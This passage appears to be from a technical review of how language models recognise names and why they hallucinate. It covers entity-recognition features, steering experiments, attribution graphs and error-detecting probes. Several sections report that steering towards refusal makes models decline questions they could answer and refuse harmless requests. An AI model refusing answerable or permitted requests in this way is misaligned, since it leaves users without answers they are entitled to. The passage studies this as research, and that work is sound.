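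In *Hallucination Basins* (2026), the false answers form a basin. This approach was close to guessing on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The paper attributes this to the model retrieving a learned misconception as confidently as a true fact. Liang and colleagues scored 0.858 on the same questions, but only with centres taken from the model's own correct answers to them. With centres taken from capitals, they scored 0.476.

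## Do models represent whether they recognise a name?

When Cheang and colleagues asked about obscure people, most of the wrong answers hardly depended on the person's name. If a model's hidden states show that it doesn't recognise a name, researchers could spot many confabulations before the model writes anything. The known-entity feature and its counterpart for names such as "Michael Joordan", the *unknown-entity feature*, both of which Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, seem to carry this information.

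### Finding the two features

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. They had Gemma 2 complete sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as *known* if the model got at least two attributes right, such as a film's director and genre, and *unknown* if it got every attribute wrong. The researchers discarded names with exactly one right answer.

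They then used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave every feature in every layer a separation score:

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

Suppose a feature is active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones. Its score for players is the difference, 0.70. For unknown-entity features, the subtraction is reversed. If the first feature also scores 0.60 for films, 0.50 for cities and 0.65 for songs, its lowest score is 0.50. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so this feature would rank above one that scored 0.90 for players but only 0.05 for songs, perhaps because it responded to basketball rather than to familiar names. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

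In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types were also in the middle layers, which is roughly where we would expect them based on the three-step account of recall.

Two checks support the labels. The first used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures for equivalent features were 76% and 13%. The second check tested whether the features track how predictable the words are, since the end of a famous title is easy to guess from its beginning. The features' activity had almost no correlation with the probability that the model had assigned to the token.

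The song test also shows that a single feature can miss many unfamiliar names. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature failed to activate on nearly half of the titles, although the model had probably never seen most of those songs.

### Steering the model to decline

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before Google trained it as a chatbot. Ferrando and colleagues used the same features to steer the chat version, which sometimes declines to answer questions for lack of information. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and added one of the two directions, starting at the end of the name.

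Raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, for all four types of name. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, so the invented answer about the non-existent Wilson Brown is not typical of its effect. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity direction.

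The result depends on how strongly the researchers steer the model. Without steering, Gemma generated the answer that Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model, came from Berlin. When they raised the unknown-entity feature with a strength of 200 to 400, the model declined to answer. At 500, still within the range they used for the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player. At 1,100, it generated an irrelevant instruction about baseball.

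Steering had less effect on the model's statements about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

Effects on refusals were also weaker in the two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals.

### How the features change attention

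Recognising a name might affect a model's recall as well as whether it declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that two of the attention heads that extract attributes in Gemma 2 2B attend more to known names than to unknown ones. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes tokens including "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

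A head compares a *query*, which it computes from the hidden state at the last position, with a *key*, which it computes from the hidden state at the name. Leaving out some scaling, the match is

match = q · k, where k = Wx

An attention head attends more to a name when the match between its query q and the name's key k, measured by q · k, is larger. The key is k = Wx, where x is the hidden state at the name and W is a matrix of the head's parameters. Adding a feature with direction d and strength α to x changes the match by α × (q · Wd), so a feature at the name can make later heads attend to the name more or less.

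The steering results agree with this. Raising the unknown-entity feature at a name reduced attention to that name, even if it was known, and raising the known-entity feature increased attention to unknown names. To check that these effects didn't come just from disturbing the model, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

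| Model | Known-entity feature increased attention more | Unknown-entity feature reduced attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The failure in Gemma 2 9B may come from the choice of feature, since the second-best unknown-entity feature passed 9 of the 10 comparisons.

### A feature that predicts errors

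Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty about the whole question. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and read its hidden states at a marker just before the answer. They left out questions that the model declined, and compared how active each feature was before right and wrong answers:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a feature's average activity, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of answers, with subscript 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. A value far from zero means the two groups differ by more than ordinary variation would explain. The researchers again chose features that worked across types of name, but dropped basketball players because the model declined to answer almost all questions about them.

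The best predictor of errors was an "unknown" feature, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a report that the cause of a fire is under investigation. The model therefore has some information about its own uncertainty even when it answers. But the AUROC doesn't show whether the feature can separate corrupted recall from confabulation.

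### A direction for invented names

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) used more varied questions, closer to what people ask a chatbot. They wrote about 1,500 prompts in eight categories, half about real things and half about invented ones, such as the protein "Chlorokinase" or the English word "Brindish". They recorded Llama 3 8B's hidden state at the end of each prompt, at layer 14 of 32. They then compressed these states to two dimensions, trained a classifier to separate real from invented names in one category, and tested it on the other seven.

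| Category used for training | Accuracy on the other categories |
|---|---|
| Celebrities | 95.8% |
| Art and culture | 94.6% |
| Proteins | 93.9% |
| Legal questions | 90.0% |
| English words | 89.0% |
| French words | 83.6% |
| Airports | 74.3% |
| Medical questions | 51.2% |

A classifier trained on medical questions failed, but one trained on celebrities got 91.5% of the medical questions right, where guessing would give 50%. The compression step probably caused the failure, because it keeps the main ways in which the states vary, and in the medical set these may have little to do with whether the names are real.

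The signal depends on the task as well as the name. Ardoin and colleagues also trained the classifier on prompts that asked what the last letter of a celebrity's name was, or whether the name rhymed with "morning". These prompts used the same real and invented names, but accuracy on the other categories fell to about 50%. At the end of the prompt, the model seems to represent whether it can answer the question rather than simply whether the name is familiar.

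The steering direction was the difference between the model's average states for real and invented celebrities, and it was applied to the other categories. Steering the model away from the invented side made it confabulate less, and its answers about real names didn't get worse unless the steering was extreme. Without steering, Llama listed headaches and facial pain as early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", but with steering it replied that there was no such disorder.

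Ardoin and colleagues got similar results in two Qwen2.5 models, and the method had fewer side effects on real names in the larger one, which has 14 billion parameters. It did much worse on Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, where only the direction from protein questions carried over well to other categories (82%).

### Does the model rely on these features?

Steering pushes a feature to an extreme value, so it may not show how the model normally decides. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this on the two features from Gemma 2 2B.

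They first confirmed the original findings. On 800 names, the known-entity feature separated known names from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases, as the original experiment did, would have given 92% instead of 79%.

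Che and Li then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the end of the name, on 400 new questions about unknown names.

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (typically about 5, never above 32) | 37.0% |
| Set to 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| Set to 117.8, the value that steering produces | 49.0% |

The feature made almost no difference within its natural range. Another test paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined to answer the questions about unknown names 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced only 12% of this gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

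The tests can detect an effect, since setting a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points. Despite the weak results for single features, the model could still use whether it recognises a name. Che and Li also tested the average difference between the hidden states for known and unknown names, which can combine many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the gap. Removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7%, perhaps because the model holds the same information elsewhere. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%.

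Other replications in 2026 also found a clear signal but had mixed success using it to change the model's behaviour. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it didn't make the model better at declining the right questions. Removing 200 features raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero.

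Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 on, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, though this is easier when many of the names sound made up. One feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't make the model decline to answer more often. The feature is in layer 22 of 26, so few layers remained in which it could affect the output.

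Galeone and colleagues argue that one direction reveals an invented name and a different one makes the model decline. Their cosine similarity was only 0.12. When the researchers rotated the first direction by 15 degrees towards the second and steered with the result, Gemma declined 60% of questions about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real things. But the test included just 30 questions about plausible inventions. And Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented name without any steering, even though its two directions were nearly as far apart.

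The largest steering effect comes from a bigger model than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma 4 12B along a single direction for familiarity. Steering one way raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way cut the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. So model size alone probably doesn't explain the weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

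### A familiar name and a missing fact

A model can recognise a name without having stored the fact it is asked for. Ferrando and colleagues labelled a film as known if the model got its director and genre right, even if it had not stored the running time. If the model then makes up a running time, it is confabulating about a known name.

The labels may also be wrong for the name as a whole, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model might guess a song's genre from its title or a city's country from its spelling, and two lucky guesses are enough for a name to be labelled known. A name could also be labelled unknown because the model stores facts about it but fails to produce them. The researchers didn't try rewording the questions, cueing the model or letting it think, so some of the unknown names may be cases of failed recall.

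Ardoin and colleagues collected one answer that clearly shows the first problem. Llama 3 8B's answer about Hangzhou's airport, which is real, gave a figure of over 1.5 million passengers a day. That would be more than 500 million a year, several times the traffic of the world's busiest airport. The researchers classed this prompt as factual because the airport exists. Their direction therefore separates real names from invented ones, which is not the same as separating recall from confabulation.

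Recognition is also a matter of degree. Brzezinka trained probes to separate real Polish names from invented ones, using athletes, cities, writers and musicians. In Bielik 11B, a Polish model, the probe's score rose with the name's Wikipedia readership (a rank correlation of 0.57). The correlation was only 0.09 in Gemma 4 12B, which is not specialised in Polish. Extra training on Polish text raised it from 0.19 to 0.36 in a Llama model, which suggests that the signal reflects how much text about a name the model was trained on. Bielik's accuracy also rose with readership, from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of the names to 68% for the most-viewed tenth.

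An obscure real name can therefore look much like an invented one. In Brzezinka's earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a similar signal separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.82. The Bielik models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes even though their hidden states marked the names as unfamiliar. The paper warns against using the signal to detect false statements about familiar names, since a model can invent details about those too.

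Newer chatbots also sometimes claim to recognise names that researchers made up. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of these names, compared with about 5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from asking the models, so they don't show whether the internal signal was wrong or the models failed to use it.

An unfamiliar name doesn't prove that the fact is missing either, because the same thing can have a common name and a rare one. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B questions about 500 things under both names. For example, they asked for the genre of the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and for the genre of "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. If a model answers correctly under the common name but wrongly under the rare one, then by this test it stores the fact, and the wrong answer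 is corrupted recall.

Copying the known-entity feature's value from the common name to the rare one didn't help (−0.2 points). Copying the whole hidden state at the end of the name recovered nearly all of the difference (10.6 points). In these cases, recall seems to fail at the first step, subject enrichment.

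## What makes a model decline instead of making something up?

A model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer questions about it. In all four families of chat model that Brzezinka tested, hidden states separated real Polish names from invented ones. But only one of the twelve models, Gemma 4 12B, ever declined to answer on its own. Qwen3 14B answered confidently, but was right only 16% of the time even about the most-viewed tenth of the names. So something else must turn that signal into a refusal.

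Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, decline instead of guessing. In one example, they gave the model only the start of a sentence about an invented person, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. That is a sensible guess for a text predictor, because the next words almost certainly name a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model not to guess when it answers as an assistant.

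### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines

To see what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs with a dictionary of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They could then draw an *attribution graph*, a map of how the active features affect each other and the next word for one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. Each link in the graph has a strength:

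contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Here s is a feature and t is a later one. If the weight is negative, s inhibits t. Feature t is active if all the contributions to it add up to more than a threshold.

On the Batkin question, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology, so it opens with one. In other texts, these "can't answer" features are active where an assistant corrects a question or reports that it lacks information.

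The "can't answer" features get part of their activation from features that are active in almost any chat. They get more from "unknown name" features, which respond to the pieces of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. So the model declines by default in a chat, and a name strengthens that default unless the model recognises it.

Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature is active when its total input is above 0, and the chat format contributes 5. An unknown name such as Batkin adds 3, so the total is 8 and the feature is active. For Jordan, the "unknown name" features add nothing and the "known answer" features contribute −9, so the total is −4 and the feature is inactive. The word "basketball" comes from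 separate links, one from the Jordan features and one from features that promote sports in general.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the original model. Boosting the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

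But boosting the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, although the account predicts it should. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li similarly found that the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B barely affected refusals within its natural range.

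### A familiar name without the fact

The same mechanism might explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined. Its "can't answer" features were active, but its "known answer" features were not. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

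When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

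Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name switched off the model's default refusal, although the model hadn't learned the titles of any of his papers. Once it had started to answer, the most plausible title was that of a famous paper in his field.

The intervention supports the claim about recognition, but the experiment doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. Karpathy has written several widely cited papers, and he co-wrote a different one with "ImageNet" in its title. The model may have stored one of his papers and confused it with a more famous one, which would make the error corrupted recall. Asking the question in ten different wordings would have been a simple check.

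It is also unclear what the "known answer" features respond to. Lindsey and colleagues say the features seem to respond to more than familiar names, but don't know how the model determines whether it has an answer. The model may only be estimating, from the people or things in the question, whether it is likely to have one.

### What attribution graphs miss

The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those. The Karpathy answer is the only natural hallucination they traced in this part of the study. It shows that misfired recognition can happen, but not how many of the model's false answers it causes.

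The graphs also describe a replacement for the model, not the model itself. In a small research model, the best replacement network predicted the same next word as the original on only about half of the prompts, after the researchers excluded the easiest words. For each prompt, they then add correction terms that make the output match exactly but that nobody can interpret. A graph can therefore give the right output through a different mechanism from the model's, which is why the interventions on the original model matter.

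Another gap is that the method takes the model's attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature that is active after option B, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. This is a serious limitation for studying recall, because Ferrando and colleagues found that recognition features also change how much later attention heads attend to a name, and an attribution graph would not capture this effect.

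Hallucinations are even harder to explain this way, because the graphs show only active features and the crucial ones are inactive. A graph of the Karpathy answer would leave out any "can't answer" features that recognition had fully suppressed. The researchers knew to look for these features because they had compared Jordan with Batkin, but they might have no such pair for an unfamiliar kind of error.

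### Steering only the first word

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for a simpler control, a single direction that would turn false answers into refusals. The main tests used Qwen3 1.7B and 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. Kazei calls all the wrong answers confabulations, but didn't test whether the model stored the facts. For example, the model named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, but it might well answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

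Kazei trained a probe to distinguish whether the model was about to decline or give a wrong answer, using the hidden state just before the first word of the answer. The probe did better than classifiers that saw only the question. When its direction was converted into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, the top ten were all versions of "as". This fits how the model usually declines, with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

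Kazei then added this direction to the hidden state once, before the model wrote anything. The strengths in the table are multiples of the hidden state's average size. Positive numbers push the model towards refusal and negative ones away from it. Each group has 30 questions.

| Response without steering | Result after steering | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
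| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Declines | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Declined | Declines | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Declined | Wrong | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |
| Correct | Wrong | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 33% |

Strong steering made nearly every wrong answer open like a refusal, but only 30% became real refusals. In most of the others, the model wrote the opening and then answered anyway. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model named Luis Llosa without steering. With steering, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which was also wrong.

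Kazei got a similar result without changing the hidden state. Forcing the answer to begin with "As" produced refusals on 37% of the questions, and forcing it to begin with "No" produced refusals on 27%. Random directions produced refusals on at most 13% at strengths up to +0.9. So the direction seems to do little more than determine the first word, after which the model continues as it would from any such opening.

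Pushing the other way left 93–100% of correct answers intact, which suggests that the direction doesn't carry the facts themselves. It turned most refusals into wrong answers and almost none into correct ones. But all 147 refusals came from questions about events that Kazei had classed as later than the model's training data, so the model probably had few of these facts stored. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models also refuse when they do have the fact stored.

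Steering the model towards refusal, which was meant to stop false answers, did more damage. At the two highest strengths, about a third of the correct answers became wrong. The model had answered those questions correctly without steering, so the new errors are corrupted recall if one correct answer is enough to count a fact as stored.

The results vary between models. In Gemma 2 2B, a push about six times the size of the hidden state turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Pushes no larger than the state itself turned 30–40% into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. Llama 3.2 3B gave only 12 wrong answers suitable for the test. Large pushes in either direction turned most of them into refusals, so the size of the push probably mattered more than its direction.

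### Is declining always the default?

Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to look for differences between refusals and wrong answers in Qwen3 1.7B. One feature was active before every refusal and before 49% of the wrong answers. Adding this feature to the hidden state made all 30 wrong answers in the test begin like refusals.

The search found no equivalent for wrong answers. The features most closely associated with them concerned the topic, phrasing or format of an answer. Kazei concludes that confabulation has no special marker in this model, because the model is answering in the usual way without the necessary fact. That explanation is reasonable, but the search could have missed a marker. The autoencoder came from the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat version's hidden states. The wrong answers were also a mixed group,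 and if many were corrupted recall, they may not have shared a marker.

The direction that Ardoin and colleagues found separates invented names from real ones, so it isn't a counterexample. Kazei compared responses instead, and many of the wrong responses were about real people and films.

Kazei argues that Qwen3 1.7B answers unless something triggers a refusal, which is the opposite of Claude 3.5 Haiku's default. The trigger seems to be a recent date. The model got 156 of the 296 questions about earlier events wrong and didn't decline any. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude and declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to training after the next-word stage. This seems likely because the model families differ so much, but the experiment didn't vary the training. Kazei also didn't trace a circuit in Llama, so its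 known similarity to Claude is only in behaviour.

There is some evidence that recognition and refusal are also linked in Gemma 4 12B. The model declined questions about seven of 42 well-known Polish athletes, and Brzezinka found that these seven were mostly the ones whose names looked least familiar in its hidden states (AUROC 0.955). But among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity signal hardly predicted which questions the model would decline (AUROC about 0.6). Later layers did predict this, so the model seems to use more than familiarity when it declines.

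Whether a model declines may also depend on the question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that some relations are easier to complete than others. In a *linear* relation, roughly the same simple transformation leads from any subject's hidden state to its attribute. A model can apply this transformation to a person it knows nothing about and get a plausible answer, which may hide its lack of information. In a test with invented subjects and 15 relations, the made-up answers were more often of the right type for more linear relations, as the theory predicts. A model might therefore decline one question about an unfamiliar name but invent an answer to another.

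### When fewer refusals mean more errors

The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of whether an intervention has helped. Vicentino removed 200 features from Qwen3.6-27B, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of removing random features. By the usual statistical standard, this looked like a way to improve the model's judgement about when to decline.

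But checking the answers with another language model revealed the 15-point rise in wrong answers about known names. Responses that were neither right nor wrong, which presumably include the refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The model answered more questions about names it recognised, as a better-calibrated model might, but the additional answers were false.

Vicentino calls this induced confabulation. Some of it may be corrupted recall, since the model answered 8% of the questions correctly before the researcher removed the features and none afterwards. Those lost answers can explain at most 8 points of the 15-point rise in wrong answers, so at least 7 points must have come from questions where the model had previously given neither a right nor a wrong answer.

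Increasing refusals can have the opposite drawback. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied three reasons for Qwen3 4B to decline: a missing fact, an ambiguous question and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed in only one detail. In one pair, the questions are who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. In another, the question is when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version.

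The average difference between the hidden states in each set of pairs gave a direction for that set's reason for declining. Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model decline more often, but it also made it decline questions it should have answered. Each direction also affected the other two kinds of refusal, which suggests the three share a component. Steering a model to admit ignorance could therefore also make it refuse harmless requests.

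### Does the circuit explain corrupted recall?

The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku affects whether the model answers, while other features determine what the answer is. Combining the two gives six possible outcomes:

| | Recognition switches off the refusal | The refusal stays on |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores the fact and recalls it | Correct answer | Unnecessary refusal |
| The model stores the fact, but a wrong answer wins | Corrupted recall | Refusal that prevents an error |
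| The model lacks the fact | Confabulation, barring a lucky guess | Appropriate refusal |

Misfired recognition explains confabulation well, at least about familiar names. The model has no answer, so the refusal should have stayed active. In corrupted recall, the model stores the answer and recognition hasn't misfired, so the error is in the recall itself. The circuit explains only why the model didn't decline to answer.

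Other evidence fits this division. Cheang and colleagues found that when a model gave wrong answers based on strong associations with a person, it used information about that person much as it did when answering correctly. If Claude works similarly, such errors should activate its "known answer" features too. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by expressing doubt about a fact it has stored. Llama 2 replied that Isaac Barrow's field was unclear, although it could complete another sentence with "mathematics".

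But this is an inference from different models. Lindsey and colleagues didn't trace the circuit on a question that Claude was known to answer correctly or wrongly depending on the wording. The Llama model that named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under one prompt and the Arctic fox under another would suit such a comparison. If its "known answer" features were equally active both times, something else must have caused the error. If they were weaker before the wrong answer, that would be some warning that recall was going badly, and training might teach the model to use it.

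Strengthening the default refusal could stop both kinds of false answer. Refusing is right when the model lacks the fact, but when recall is corrupted, a refusal would leave the user without an answer that the model could have given if asked another way.

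## Can a probe tell the two kinds of error apart?

If a chatbot could detect corrupted recall as it happened, it could try the question again in other words and save its refusals for facts it lacks. That would take a signal in the hidden states that differs between the two errors. Researchers have built many probes to catch false answers, and some work well, but most of them do one of the easier jobs in this list:

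- *Right or wrong.* The probe predicts whether an answer is correct, and all errors count the same.
- *Refusal or false answer.* The probe predicts whether the model will decline or answer wrongly, as Kazei's probe for Qwen3 1.7B did.
- *Corrupted recall or confabulation.* The probe predicts whether a model that answers falsely has stored the right answer.

A probe can be good at detecting errors but bad at telling the two kinds apart. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B that push the model towards the wrong answer and away from the right one. They trained a single classifier on the top 100 features and chose not to divide the errors into types. A feature can favour the wrong answer whether or not the model has stored the right one, so a high classifier score means only that the answer is probably false.

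### Sorting answers three ways

Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of error apart. For each model and each of their four altered prompts, they aimed to collect 1,000 correct answers, 1,000 wrong answers to questions the model always got right under a plain prompt, and 1,000 wrong answers to questions it never got right. They gave the classifier the hidden state at the last token of each answer, training it on 70% of the examples and testing it on the rest.

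With snowballing prompts, which begin with wrong answers to other questions, the classifier put 60–70% of the answers in the right group at its best layer. With the three milder prompts, it classified about 50% correctly. Random guessing would give 33%. When the classifier had to separate only the two kinds of error, where guessing would give 50%, its accuracy sometimes came close to 80% with snowballing prompts and stayed above chance with the others.

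So the hidden states contain some information about the distinction, but too little for a developer to rely on in choosing a remedy. The advantage over guessing may also be smaller than it looks. On TriviaQA, the milder prompts produced only 639 to 988 corrupted-recall errors per model. If the other two groups stayed at 1,000 each, a classifier that always predicted one of those groups could score up to 38%.

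Differences between the prompts are a more serious worry. The corrupted-recall errors appeared only under altered prompts, whereas the researchers identified missing facts with a plain one. If the hidden states had come from those different prompts, the classifier could have done well just by detecting which prompt was used. Simhi and colleagues report that all the examples used similar prompts, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation.

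The classifier did best with prompts that contain wrong answers, so it may have detected the model copying a pattern of wrong answers, which is a special kind of corrupted recall. To check whether the signal was more general, Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier on snowballing prompts to separate correct answers from corrupted recall, then tested it on the Alice-Bob prompts about a weak student. At layer 15, it was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than a classifier trained on Alice-Bob prompts, but still above chance, so some of the signal carries over between prompts. The test left out questions that the model never got right, however, so it doesn't show that the difference between corrupted recall and confabulation carries over.

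The choice of training examples also mattered. Researchers often train error detectors on questions paired with ready-made right and wrong answers, without checking what the particular model gets wrong. Classifiers trained this way were always worse at catching corrupted recall than classifiers trained on the model's own errors. Classifiers trained on the model's own errors could even predict corrupted recall to some extent at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. That would be early enough to try another wording, though the test again compared corrupted recall only with correct answers.

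### Probes that detect recall

Cheang and colleagues suggest why corrupted recall might be hard to detect. They tested several detectors on associated errors, which depend strongly on the person in the question, and unassociated errors, which hardly do. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 more of each. They repeated this with five random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUROC on LLaMA.

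| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Readership of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Asking again gave a similar contrast. A detector based on whether five responses agreed reached 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

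In practice, unassociated errors are much easier to detect than associated ones. At one threshold, the researchers caught 87% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging about 8% of correct answers. When they looked for associated errors at the same threshold, they caught only 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Mixing both kinds of error in the training data also lowered the AUROC for unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

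Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. That would explain why a probe has trouble telling a strong but false association, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", from a correct answer.

This reading fits most of the numbers. The attention result is partly circular, since the error labels also depend on attention to the name, but page readership shows the same contrast. Readership alone reaches 0.87 on unassociated errors, and the best probe scores only 0.06 higher. On associated errors, readership is useless, but the best probe reaches 0.69. If hidden states reflected only recall, the probe's score should be close to 0.5.

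The same results suggest a way to sort errors. If associated errors look like correct answers and unassociated ones don't, a probe should be able to separate the two kinds among answers already known to be wrong. This would still not show whether the model had stored the right answer.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states do contain information about which answer is true, even when the model gives a different one. They tested four models from the Mistral and Llama families on ten datasets. How well a probe worked depended heavily on which token's hidden state it read. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to read is the word "Hartford" rather than the end of the sentence. On TriviaQA, a probe for the chat version of Mistral 7B had an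 AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer itself.

Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to select the answer most likely to be correct. This hardly helped on questions that the model usually got right. But accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. In one such group, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one at least once. These errors are corrupted recall by Kim's standard, which requires only one correct answer, and the probe could often pick out the right answer even though the model tended not to give it.

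The researchers also trained probes to predict how the 30 answers would vary. The probes detected questions that drew more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) much better than questions that repeatedly drew the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Neither result separates corrupted recall from confabulation, because each group includes both questions where the right answer appeared at least once and questions where it never did.

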